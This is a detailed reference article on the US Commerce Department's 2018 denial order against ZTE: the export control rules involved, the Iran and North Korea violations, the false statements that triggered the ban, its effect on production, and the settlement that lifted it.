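# The April 2018 US denial order against ZTE

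## ZTE, US export controls and the 2017 settlement

On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks and mobile phones, from obtaining American goods, software and technology for seven years. Within about three weeks the company said its main operations had stopped, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July under a new settlement. People still cite the case because a single administrative order, without a court ruling, stopped a company of that size by cutting off parts it could not quickly replace.

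### The company

The order named ZTE Corporation, of Shenzhen, and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun, which US officials together call ZTE. Investors connected with China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry founded the business in 1985, and its shares trade in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The law firm Steptoe wrote in 2016 that ZTE operated in 160 countries. Its core products were wireless networks, telephone exchanges, optical transmission gear and the software to run them, which it sold to operators such as China Mobile and Vodafone. It also sold nearly 50 million smartphones in 2015, according to press figures collected by the law firm Akin Gump. ZTE bought many of the components for its network equipment and phones from American suppliers.

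In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017), Ross called ZTE China's second largest telecommunications company and the fourth largest in the world. That ranking only makes sense among equipment makers, since operators like China Mobile are far bigger. In the United States, ZTE focused on cheap phones for discount and prepaid carriers. By April 2018 it was the fourth largest smartphone seller there, according to *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), a client note from the law firm Covington.

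The Chinese state owned part of ZTE through a holding company that held 27.4% of ZTE's shares in mid-2019. Two state-owned enterprises owned 48.5% of the holding company and nominated five of its nine directors, while a company belonging to ZTE's founders owned 49% and nominated the other four. The state's indirect stake in ZTE was therefore only about 13%, but its nominees were a majority on the board of the holding company, ZTE's largest shareholder. ZTE described itself as "state-owned and private-run".

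### How US rules reach a foreign company

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs and enforces them. The rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines. These include anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is now. They also include foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content or are the direct product of certain US technology or software.

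A foreign-made product comes under the EAR when controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, called the *de minimis* threshold. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. Suppose a Malaysian factory builds a $1,000 network switch containing $200 of US chips that would need a licence for either China or Iran. Because the chips make up 20% of the switch's value, it comes under the EAR if the factory sells it to Iran, but not if it sells it to China. With $300 of the same chips, the sale to China would come under the EAR too. Some sensitive categories have no threshold, so any amount of US content brings the product under the EAR.

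These rules apply to an item regardless of who sells it. A US-made chip in a Taiwanese warehouse is still subject to the EAR, and a Taiwanese distributor who supplies it to a forbidden buyer breaks US law. Jones Day's *U.S. Restricts Exports and Reexports to ZTE* (2016) stressed this to foreign clients when BIS first restricted ZTE. According to Covington, by 2018 the civil penalty was $295,141 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, and criminal cases could bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS could also put the seller on a restricted list, which is probably the most important threat to a foreign manufacturer that needs American parts.

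Many ordinary products subject to the EAR are classed as EAR99, which means the government's control list does not name them. Sellers can usually send these products to China without a licence, unless the buyer is under a restriction.

### The Entity List and the denial order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used two export restrictions against ZTE. One, the Entity List, names parties to whom exporters may ship specified items only with a licence. According to BIS's *Temporary General License* (2016), a committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds a name by majority vote and removes one by unanimous vote. The test is whether the party poses a risk to US national security or foreign policy.

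A denial order is a sanction that bars the named party from taking part in transactions in items subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from supplying that party. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement issues it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*, so there is no committee vote.

An Entity List entry covers only the items BIS specifies in it, so some listed companies could still receive a US-made ceramic capacitor, classed as EAR99 and worth a few cents, without a licence. ZTE's 2016 entry covered every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted. A distributor that could otherwise have sent the capacitor to Shenzhen without a licence would have had to apply for one, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

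The denial order of 2018 also covered every item subject to the EAR. Wiley Rein warned clients the next day, in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), that this included even common, off-the-shelf EAR99 components. The two instruments therefore covered the same items but differed on licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) forbade ZTE to apply for, obtain or use any licence. A distributor selling to ZTE had no ordinary licence to seek either. BIS could authorise a sale only on written request and on an "exceptional basis", a phrase Covington quoted from the rules.

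The Entity List and the denial order also differed on servicing. A typical Entity List requirement, such as the one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017), covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items and has no separate clause on repair work. A technician could therefore repair a ZTE machine with parts and tools that were not subject to the EAR. The denial order barred anyone from installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing a US-exported item subject to the EAR if it was in ZTE's possession. It also barred servicing a ZTE machine of any origin if the work used a US-exported item subject to the EAR, so soldering the capacitor into a Chinese-built base station that ZTE owned would have been a violation.

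Neither instrument prohibited sales that involved no items subject to the Export Administration Regulations. How much this helped ZTE depended on how much of its production could continue without those items.

### Iran, North Korea and the destroyed records

The case that led to the denial order began in November and December 2010, when ZTE signed two contracts for telephone networks in Iran. One customer was Tamin/Rightel, a new mobile operator set up by a state-owned fund. The other was the Telecommunications Company of Iran, whose majority owner was a consortium that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps owned or controlled. The US embargo prohibited supplying either customer with US-origin equipment without authorisation, which ZTE never sought.

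The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the facts in a charging letter published with its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, and ZTE later admitted every allegation in the letter. According to the letter, the Iranian customers would not have made the deals without American routers, servers, databases and other items. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* puts the US-origin goods that ZTE shipped to Iran between 2010 and 2016 at about $32 million. That was a small share of the contracts and sales that ZTE won, which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

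ZTE first planned to buy those parts through a front company, Beijing 8 Star. Suppliers would not deal with a firm that had no credit history, so ZTE mostly shipped the American goods itself, packed between foreign ones to hide them from customs officers. In the late summer of 2011, ZTE's Legal Department drafted a memorandum, which four senior executives signed, including the chief executive. They proposed setting up more "isolation companies" to stand between ZTE and its customers in embargoed countries. The lawyers also warned, more than six years before the denial order, that ZTE could face heavy fines, prison for managers, and a place on a US "Blacklist" that would stop it from buying American products.

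In March 2012 Reuters reported on some of the Iranian business, and BIS served a subpoena on ZTE's US subsidiary. ZTE suspended its shipments that May. In November 2013, after a meeting chaired by the chief executive, it planned to resume them against the view of its own legal team, and from July 2014 another Chinese company carried the goods. Starting that August, ZTE's outside lawyers assured US investigators that the shipments had ended in 2012, unaware that this was false, although the senior managers who approved the statements knew.

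The case also covered 283 shipments to North Korea. Between February 2010 and June 2015, ZTE supplied a state-owned company there with telecommunications equipment containing US parts, knowing that the shipments needed US authorisation and had none.

By January 2016 ZTE's managers were worried about a forensic accounting firm that the company had hired at its outside lawyers' request. They formed a 13-member "Contract Data Induction Team" to remove all records of Iranian business after March 2012 from the company's databases, then gave the accountants the falsified data. ZTE's systems erased the team's emails every night. Any member who disclosed the work would owe the company 1 million renminbi, about $150,000.

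BIS put ZTE on the Entity List on 8 March 2016, in the last month of the team's work. Unusually, it also published two internal ZTE documents, one of them the 2011 memorandum. The full restriction lasted 16 days, until BIS issued a temporary general licence on 24 March that restored the access ZTE had before the listing. BIS extended the licence four times, until 29 March 2017, on condition that ZTE co-operated. Sixteen days was too short to show what a lasting cutoff would have done, but the restriction apparently led ZTE to negotiate, according to *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*, a news summary from the Benton Institute.

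ZTE obtained that first licence before its lawyers corrected its false account on 6 April. The Bureau of Industry and Security later cited the renewed supply of American goods as a benefit ZTE had gained by its deception.

### The terms of the 2017 settlement

On 7 March 2017 US officials announced a settlement between ZTE and three departments. ZTE admitted 380 violations of the EAR. These were one conspiracy to supply Iran, 283 shipments to North Korea, and 96 acts of evasion, in which it made false statements or destroyed or hid records. It also agreed to plead guilty in a federal court in Texas to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. The penalties came to about $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million.

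| Authority | Penalty | Payable | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | $661,000,000 | $361,000,000 | $300,000,000 |
| Justice Department | $430,488,798 | $430,488,798 | none |
| Treasury Department | $100,871,266 | $100,871,266 | none |
| Total | $1,192,360,064 | $892,360,064 | $300,000,000 |

Besides the financial penalty, ZTE received seven years' probation from BIS, starting on 23 March 2017, during which it had to submit six audit reports on its compliance with US export law. The independent monitor required by the plea agreement was to prepare the first three, and an outside auditor acceptable to BIS the rest. ZTE also had to train its staff, keep its export records accessible from the United States and let US officials check where American items had ended up. When BIS asked, ZTE had to disclose truthfully all factual information about its past conduct or any possible new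 violation, with exceptions for legal privilege and Chinese state secrets.

The settlement backed these duties with a suspended denial order. If ZTE broke any of the terms, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could activate the order for seven years and demand the remaining $300 million. If ZTE kept to the terms for seven years, BIS would waive both. BIS had already written the full text of the order, including the two company names and the bans on licences and servicing.

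The settlement's conditions did not distinguish between serious and minor breaches. A false statement to BIS could trigger the same sanction as another shipment to Iran, though BIS had discretion over whether to impose it. ZTE ultimately breached the conditions by making false statements in letters about disciplining staff.

On 29 March 2017 BIS took ZTE off the Entity List and, in the same notice, added Shi Lirong, the former chief executive who had signed the 2011 memorandum. The temporary licence lapsed because ZTE no longer needed it. American suppliers could sell to the company without the list's extra licence requirement as long as the denial order stayed suspended.

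## The false statements and the order of 15 April 2018

The denial order stayed suspended for just under thirteen months. BIS activated it because ZTE had written two letters describing how it was punishing staff for the Iranian business and the cover-up, and much of that description was untrue.

### The two letters

ZTE's outside lawyers sent the first letter on 30 November 2016, while the company was negotiating its settlement. In it, ZTE cited "self-initiated" disciplinary measures, some already taken and some to follow soon, as evidence that its leadership took compliance seriously. These modest measures were letters of reprimand and cuts of 30% to 50% to some bonuses for 2016.

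ZTE sent the second letter on 20 July 2017, four months into its probation, to confirm that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. The letter went to the court's compliance monitor as well as the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Day Pitney's *White Collar Roundup* (2018). US agents had asked to interview nearly all of the nine during the investigation. Some had signed the 2011 memorandum on evading US controls, or appeared in it as a "project core member", and some had met the then chief executive to discuss how to keep evading the controls. Three had been on the team that destroyed records in 2016.

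In the two letters, ZTE said it had disciplined or would discipline a total of 39 people. Commerce officials told Reuters that ZTE was to dismiss four senior employees and either reprimand 35 others or reduce their bonuses (Freifeld and Stecklow, 2018, *U.S. bans American companies from selling to China's ZTE*). ZTE did dismiss the four, who were apparently the officials whose removal the 2017 plea agreement required. JD Supra lists those officials as the chief executive, the general counsel and the executive vice presidents for sales and logistics.

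### The request for pay records

On 2 February 2018 BIS asked ZTE for a status report on everyone identified in the letters, including their job titles, responsibilities, pay and bonuses since 7 March 2017. ZTE had planned to announce the 2016 bonuses that March, so an honest answer would probably have shown whether it had cut them.

ZTE's lawyers told BIS on a conference call on 6 March that both letters contained false statements, and ZTE gave written notice two days later. On 13 March BIS notified ZTE that it proposed to activate the suspended sanctions. ZTE replied on 16 March with its first detailed account. On 21 March its chief legal officer, who was also acting chief compliance officer, certified that ZTE "had not executed in full certain employee disciplinary measures". Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary who had approved the 2017 settlement, signed the order on Sunday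 15 April, and the department announced it the next day.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) order identifies two main falsehoods. ZTE did not send the reprimands it had promised in November 2016 until about a month after BIS asked for the status report. It also paid all but one of the "pertinent individuals" their full 2016 bonuses, which it had said it would cut. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that ZTE had "rewarded" its staff instead of reprimanding them, but the payments BIS identified were annual bonuses, not special rewards.

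BIS did not find that ZTE had lied about all 39 people. In a footnote, Majauskas excluded the four officials covered by the plea agreement and one employee whom ZTE had never clearly claimed to have disciplined. Some of the others had resigned long before the first letter, a few as early as 2012 and 2013, and ZTE said they had left by "mutual understanding". Majauskas thought listing them had inflated the total and wrote that ZTE had not shown it ever disciplined them, but he did not treat its description of their departures as a false statement. The order gives no total for the people who went unpunished.

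ZTE's breach of the settlement consisted entirely of making false statements and failing to correct them. In the order, BIS did not accuse the company of any illegal export after the settlement.

### Whether the letters broke the settlement

The 2017 agreement with BIS did not require the reprimands and bonus cuts, although some press accounts described them as terms of the settlement. The agreement did make the suspension conditional on ZTE not violating the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) again, and section 764.2(g) of those rules prohibits false statements to BIS. ZTE could therefore have paid every bonus in full without breaching the BIS agreement, as long as it did not tell BIS that it had cut them.

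That covers the July 2017 letter, which ZTE sent during its probation. For the November 2016 letter, which ZTE sent before the probation began, Majauskas relied on a rule that treats statements to BIS as continuing in effect. Under that rule, anyone who learns that an earlier statement is no longer accurate must immediately correct it in writing. On this reasoning, ZTE was in breach from the first day of its probation, 23 March 2017, until it gave written notice on 8 March 2018. Majauskas also cited the November 2016 letter as evidence that ZTE had kept lying after April 2016, when it began correcting its earlier false account to investigators.

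The export lawyer Clif Burns disputed the order's legal basis that week on Export Law Blog. Majauskas had written that the settlement's co-operation clause "essentially" incorporated the ban on false statements, and Burns took that word as an admission that the ban was not one of the conditions. Burns also pointed out that the suspension depended on conditions "set forth above" the tenth clause of the 2017 order, but the co-operation clause is the twelfth. In Burns's reading, the actual conditions concerned audits, training and record-keeping.

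This objection is probably wrong about the July letter. Burns overlooked the first clause of the 2017 order, which lists having "committed no other violation" of the regulations among the probationary conditions. The settlement agreement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with that order ties the suspended ban to the same list. BIS therefore did not need the co-operation clause, and Majauskas weakened his order by relying on it. Burns had a better point about the November letter, where BIS's case depends on the duty to correct. ZTE later admitted the violations described in the April order in its *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with BIS, signed in June 2018.

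### ZTE's defence and BIS's answer

ZTE did not deny the false statements in its reply of 16 March, but argued that a deliberate lie would have made no sense. It asked why it would risk another $300 million and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and trimming some bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait until an internal investigation could answer that question.

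Majauskas called ZTE's reasons "red herrings". He argued that the statements were false whatever the motive, and that no further inquiry could make them true. He added that ZTE had taken irrational risks before, when it kept shipping to Iran and destroyed evidence while knowing it was under investigation. This fairly answers the claim that ZTE would never act so foolishly, but it does not show who at ZTE decided not to carry out the punishments, or whether the people who approved the letters knew. BIS made no finding on either point, though both seem relevant to how severe the penalty should have been.

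In a statement on 20 April, ZTE (2018) called the order "unacceptable" and said BIS had imposed the most severe penalty before anyone had finished establishing the facts. The company said it had found the problem itself and reported it immediately, acted against the employees who might be responsible, and hired a prominent American law firm to investigate. It also said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017, trained more than 65,000 employees and given the monitor over 132,000 pages of documents.

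ZTE's claim that it reported the false statements itself is only partly true. It told BIS about them before BIS announced any finding, but a month after BIS had asked for the information that would expose them. Wilson Sonsini concluded in a note on the order that ZTE "did not proactively disclose" them.

ZTE also threatened to go to court. In 2017 it had waived judicial review of the settlement, except in disputes over alleged breaches. A senior official told Reuters that ZTE could not appeal under Commerce's rules, but that the department had "exercised discretion" to let it submit more evidence informally.

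### Whether the penalty was proportionate

BIS could have imposed a lesser sanction, the suspended $300 million penalty. Majauskas rejected it, reasoning that $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, so a further sum of about a third as much was unlikely to. The timing supports him to some extent, since ZTE paid BIS its $361 million share around 19 May 2017 and sent the second false letter two months later. But the threat of a ban had not kept ZTE honest either, and it is unclear from this record how ZTE would have responded to a second fine imposed for this particular lie.

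Ross told the television channel CNBC on 24 May that BIS's staff had recommended the fine, "the milder one", but "I chose to do the stronger of the two remedies" to change ZTE's behaviour. Caixin Global covered the interview in *U.S. Compliance Team Could Be Part of New ZTE Punishment* (2018). By then, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Hardy (2018) in *Commerce Secretary Ross*, the ban had cost ZTE at least $3.1 billion, which was about ten times the fine.

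The law firm MassPoint's *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty* argued that the staff's advice should perhaps have prevailed, and noted that BIS could have collected the $300 million and kept the ban available for any later breach. BIS could also have imposed a one-year ban or exempted some kinds of goods, since by Majauskas's own description it could modify the suspension or activate a ban of *up to* seven years. The order does not explain why a shorter ban would not have been enough.

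The best argument for severity is that BIS depended on what ZTE told it. Most of the relevant records and people were in China, and the settlement relied heavily on ZTE's own disclosures. If the company would lie about whether it had punished the people who destroyed evidence, its assurances about where American parts ended up were not very reliable either. BIS had also warned ZTE in writing that any breach could trigger the ban, and failing to follow through would make its next warning less effective. These are good reasons for a heavy penalty, and perhaps for some period of denial, but weaker reasons for going straight to the maximum over a breach in which no goods had moved.

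A federal judge later penalised the same conduct much more lightly. In October 2018 Ed Kinkeade, who had sentenced ZTE in Texas, ruled that its false statements about disciplining 35 employees had also violated its criminal probation. He extended the monitor's term by two years, to 2022, the South China Morning Post reported. The two penalties are not directly comparable, because by then ZTE had already been through the ban and agreed to a new settlement.

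Burns suspected that the order had more to do with trade policy than with the letters. The Commerce Department said the order was "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". Ross's account shows that a member of the cabinet chose the penalty against the advice of the department's enforcement staff, but it does not prove Burns right.

The order banned exports to ZTE but did not reverse the suspension of the $300 million fine. None of its clauses requires payment, Ross described the fine and the ban as alternatives, and the June agreement credits ZTE only with the $361 million it had paid in 2017. Some press reports, including eWeek's *U.S. Bans Exports to ZTE Crippling Company’s Ability to Make Devices*, wrongly said that BIS had imposed both penalties.

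### What the order prohibited

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan held a batch of American optical chips, subject to the EAR, when the order took effect.

- **Buying.** ZTE could not order, buy or receive the chips, or even negotiate for them, so a discussion of price would have been a violation before anything was shipped. The clause also covers using, storing and selling. On its face, it therefore applied to American parts already in ZTE's warehouses.
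- **Supplying.** The distributor could not send the chips to ZTE or to anyone acting on its behalf. Nor could anyone acquire American-exported items *from* ZTE, which prevented the company from selling off surplus chips.
- **Financing.** A bank could not lend ZTE the money for the chips, because the order prohibited "financing or other support activities" that helped it obtain them. In Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order*, the law firm suggested that purely financial or investment dealings with ZTE might still be lawful.
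- **Benefiting.** ZTE could not benefit "in any way" from a transaction in such items. If another company bought the chips and passed ZTE a share of the profit, ZTE would have broken the order without ever handling them. Given its earlier use of front companies, this was a sensible precaution.
- **Servicing.** Under the repair ban described earlier, outside engineers could not service the chips once ZTE had them.

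According to Orrick, the order did not directly bind ZTE's other subsidiaries unless they were acting for one of the two named companies, though BIS could add related companies after giving them notice and a chance to comment.

The ban was to run until 13 March 2025. BIS counted the seven years from its notice of 13 March 2018, so the ban would last about a month less than seven years. The order took effect immediately. ZTE had known for a month that a ban was possible, but its suppliers had no public warning and no grace period to wind down their business with ZTE. Orrick noted that suppliers could not be sure how far they had to go to stop shipments already under way, and that even collecting payment for goods delivered before 15 April had become legally complicated.

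## How the order halted ZTE and how it was lifted, April to July 2018

American companies supplied only about a quarter of ZTE's components, but ZTE could not build most of its products without those parts. President Trump intervened publicly, and BIS lifted the ban after 89 days.

### What ZTE bought from the United States

In May 2018 a senior ZTE official told Reuters that the company had paid more than $2.3 billion to 211 US exporters in 2017. According to NDTV, which carried the report, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel, Texas Instruments, the chip maker Xilinx, the memory maker SanDisk and the optical component maker Acacia Communications had each received over $100 million. The official spoke anonymously, and ZTE had an interest in showing that the ban hurt American companies. But according to Xinhua's *US companies suffer amid punitive ban against ZTE* (2018), Acacia had told investors in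 February that ZTE provided 30% of its $385.2 million revenue for 2017, or about $116 million, which is consistent with the official's claim about Acacia.

Analysts also estimated that American companies provided 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's equipment. This figure is looser because Reuters didn't name the analysts or say whether they measured the share by number of parts or by value. It is similar to an estimate from the time of the 2017 settlement, when Perez reported in *Chips and software explain ZTE’s settlement of US sanction charges* that ZTE imported about $2.6 billion of American hardware and software a year, up to 30% of its spending on materials.

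ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* gives a cost of sales of RMB 76.1 billion for 2017, or roughly $11.3 billion, and $2.3 billion is about 20% of that. Cost of sales normally includes wages and other expenses besides parts, so it seems plausible that $2.3 billion was around 25% of spending on parts alone.

ZTE's phones depended on Qualcomm processors and on Google's Android services, which include its app store. ZTE could perhaps have switched to another maker's processors and used Android's freely available source code without Google's apps. But the research firm CCS Insight judged in *The Chips Are Down for ZTE* that such phones would be "hopelessly uncompetitive". It estimated that ZTE had shipped about 18 million handsets to the United States in 2017, and that the country made up about 30% of its worldwide phone sales.

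Network equipment needed more specialised parts. ZTE's base stations used programmable chips, which engineers configure after buying them, from Xilinx and the Intel subsidiary Altera. Its optical equipment, which carries data through fibre as light, needed tunable lasers and devices that steer separate wavelengths between fibres. Cignal AI, a research firm that follows the optical market, wrote that ZTE could buy several of these parts only from American suppliers.

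### Why losing a quarter of the parts stopped production

A base station does not work if one chip is missing, and a processor or optical module usually has no drop-in replacement. Another maker's chip may have different connections and need different software. Engineers then have to redesign the circuit board, rewrite the code and test the result before a network operator will accept it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company builds 1,000 base stations a week. Each contains $1,000 of parts, including $250 of American parts, and sells for $1,600. The company can quickly replace $150 of the American parts, such as connectors and power supplies, but not a $100 programmable chip. It has 3,000 of the chips in stock, and redesigning the base station around another chip would take 40 weeks.

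This company can still buy 90% of its parts by value, but after three weeks it cannot finish any base stations. Over the remaining 37 weeks it loses $59.2 million in sales because it lacks chips worth $3.7 million.

ZTE faced this problem with many parts at once, and Cignal AI thought redesign was unrealistic. Chinese equipment makers had built up stocks of optical components during 2016 and early 2017. According to Cignal AI, ZTE and its rival Huawei then stopped stockpiling because the industry thought the 2017 settlement had resolved the matter. Meyer (2018) wrote in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* that ZTE could not make new phones and ran out of inventory.

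Stocks of American parts would not have helped ZTE much if it followed the order strictly, because the order also barred it from using parts it already owned. In the example, production would then stop on the first day instead of after three weeks. It is unclear how much of ZTE's production stopped because parts ran out and how much because ZTE could not lawfully use the parts it had.

Some foreign suppliers also held back. Cignal AI's contacts in Japan said that Japanese optical companies would not sell to ZTE until their government gave guidance, although the order did not cover Japanese products that fell outside the EAR. Cignal AI also claimed that a Chinese supplier could not sell ZTE a chip designed with American software. That probably overstated the rules, which covered only products made with certain US software, but a cautious supplier might well have read them that way.

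The ban also covered servicing, so it affected customers who had already bought ZTE equipment. A ZTE official told Reuters that the company provided services for networks with 300 million users in Indonesia, 100 million in India and 29 million in Italy. ZTE could no longer repair many of these systems or add capacity to them, which gave operators a reason to look for another supplier even if they didn't need new equipment at the time.

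### The halt in ZTE's filings

ZTE halted trading in its Hong Kong shares before the market opened on 17 April, the day after the Commerce Department announced the order. It also halted trading in its Shenzhen shares, according to *China's ZTE halts share trading following US export ban* (2018). The next day, ZTE announced in *Delay in Publication of the 2018 First Quarterly Report* (2018) that it was postponing results due on 19 April because it was still assessing the damage.

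On 6 May, ZTE disclosed in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that it had formally asked BIS for a stay, which would have paused the ban while BIS considered its case. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that ZTE had made the request on 1 May, citing "irreparable harm" to itself, its partners and millions of consumers. The person said BIS had not acted on it.

ZTE's second *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) of that week, issued on 9 May, made headlines. ZTE wrote that, as a result of the order, "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased". It added that it had sufficient cash, was still meeting its commercial obligations where the law allowed, and was talking to US officials about changing or reversing the order. ZTE had halted these operations because it could not lawfully buy what it needed, not because it was bankrupt.

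ZTE did not define "major operating activities", and some business clearly continued. It later reported revenue of RMB 11.9 billion for April to June, 57% less than in the previous quarter, though some of that revenue came from the two weeks before the order. ZTE also kept spending on research and development. It spent RMB 5.1 billion in the first half of the year, about a quarter less than a year earlier.

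### Losses among American suppliers

The order drove down shares in optical companies on the day the department announced it. Acacia, which had drawn 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, lost 36% of its market value. Oclaro fell 15%. It had earned $105.3 million, or 18% of its revenue, from ZTE in the financial year to July 2017. Lumentum, which had agreed in March to buy Oclaro, fell 9%.

The order was less of a threat to larger suppliers. Qualcomm sold ZTE over $100 million of goods a year but expected the lost sales to reduce its earnings by only 3 cents a share in that quarter.

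Share prices fell because investors expected the ban to last for years, but the actual losses were shorter. Demand for one kind of optical module, which sends many wavelengths down a single fibre, reached a multiyear low between April and June, according to IEEE ComSoc's *LightCounting* (2018). Total sales of optical modules still rose from the previous quarter. After the ban ended, Acacia's executives expected sales to grow by nearly 40% in one quarter, with ZTE accounting for 60% of the increase.

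### Trump's statement and the trade talks

On 13 May Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". He gave "Too many jobs in China lost" as the reason and said he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), Trump acted against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials. Few readers of the April order would have expected this. Cignal AI had concluded from it that the department was unwilling to make a deal and that ZTE would not survive a year without American technology.

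By then the ban had become part of the trade dispute between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had led a delegation to Beijing in early May, where Chinese officials asked the United States to drop its threatened tariffs, treat Chinese investments equally in security reviews and reassess the ban. China's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Liu He, was about to visit Washington for more talks. The settlement that followed includes no trade concession by China, so it is unclear what, if anything, the United States gained in the talks.

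### The June settlement

BIS approved a new settlement on 8 June, which replaced its 2017 agreement with ZTE.

| Term | 2017 settlement with BIS | 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to BIS | $361 million | a further $1 billion |
| Suspended penalty | $300 million, kept by ZTE | $400 million, in escrow |
| Probation | 7 years | 10 years |
| Suspended denial order | 7 years | 10 years |
| Audit reports | 6 | 9, including one already complete |
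| Leadership | no general replacement | new boards and senior executives |

A US bank holds the $400 million in escrow for the length of the probation. If ZTE breaks the terms, the bank must hand over whatever amount BIS orders, so BIS does not have to collect from a company in China.

Under the agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also chooses a special compliance coordinator, whom ZTE pays. The coordinator serves for ten years, with at least six staff, and reports equally to BIS, ZTE's chief executive and its board. ZTE must give the coordinator access to all staff and records related to export compliance, and BIS settles any dispute between ZTE and the coordinator. This arrangement partly addresses BIS's earlier reliance on ZTE's own letters.

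The terms also required ZTE to identify all Chinese government ownership within 90 days. Within 180 days, it had to publish the export classification of every item it handled that was subject to the EAR, including parts.

If ZTE breaks any condition, BIS can impose a ten-year ban starting from the date it finds the breach. A breach found shortly before the probation ends in June 2028 could therefore bar ZTE until 2038. ZTE gave up its right to an administrative appeal against such a decision.

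The agreement required ZTE to replace both boards within 30 days and dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president, unless BIS granted an exemption. All 14 directors of ZTE Corporation resigned on 29 June, and the new board replaced the president and five executive vice presidents on 5 July. The new chairman, Li Zixue, had until then been on the payroll of Xi'an Microelectronics, a state-owned institute that held 34% of ZTE's holding company. The change of leadership did not reduce the Chinese state's influence over ZTE.

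ZTE's shares resumed trading in Hong Kong on 13 June, but the ban remained in force. ZTE said in its *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018) that it would resume the affected operations once BIS had ended the ban.

### The Senate's attempt to restore the ban

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the settlement as the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed. He promised to "closely monitor ZTE's behavior" and said BIS could cut off the company again and collect the $400 million, the trade journal AJOT reported in *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The department said the coordinator's team would monitor compliance in real time, according to Benton's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*.

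Senators from both parties moved to block the deal within days. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and the Democrats Chris Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer sponsored an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Senate added it despite late lobbying by Ross, WGBH (2018) reported. According to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, the amendment would have stopped federal officials from modifying penalties such as the denial order and barred government agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or Huawei.

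The senators called ZTE a threat to national security and argued that it had repeatedly broken US law and did not deserve another chance. In *Van Hollen, Cotton Applaud Inclusion of ZTE Amendment in NDAA*, published by his office, Van Hollen objected to letting ZTE "off the hook in the interest of Chinese jobs".

The settlement addressed only some of these complaints. It gave BIS much better means of catching another export violation, but did little about the risk that ZTE's equipment might pose in American networks, which the amendment's purchasing ban addressed more directly. Van Hollen's point about jobs is probably the hardest for the administration to answer. Ross's case rested on the threat of another ban, and Trump had just shown that a president might withdraw one within a month because of the harm it did to China. Still, ZTE had lost three months of business, its leadership and $1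 billion, so it had good reason to take the threat seriously.

On 18 June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin overstates how many cared about the ban, though some press accounts described it as a vote on ZTE. The House version did not restore the ban, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*. Congress eventually dropped the restored ban and kept restrictions on government purchases.

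### The end of the ban

BIS ended the ban on 13 July, before Congress had finished the bill. Richard Majauskas, who had signed the April order, confirmed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) that ZTE had paid the $1 billion and put the $400 million in escrow. These sums came on top of the $892 million ZTE had paid under the 2017 settlements, according to the legal blog CM Trade Law (2018). That brought the total to about $2.29 billion, including the escrow.

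ZTE was still on probation in December 2025, when The Star published the Reuters report *China's ZTE expected to pay US$1bil to the US* (2025). Two sources said ZTE might pay the US government more than $1 billion to resolve separate allegations that it had bribed foreign officials to win contracts. The 2018 settlement's conditions mainly concern export rules and ZTE's earlier agreements with US authorities, so it is not clear that a bribery settlement would allow BIS to reactivate the ban.

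### ZTE's results for 2018

ZTE reported its half-year results on 30 August, after what Reuters (2018) described as three months without operations. The table combines figures from ZTE's *2018 Interim Report Summary and Results Announcement* (2018) with those in its annual results. The bottom row excludes one-off items, the largest of which was the $1 billion penalty.

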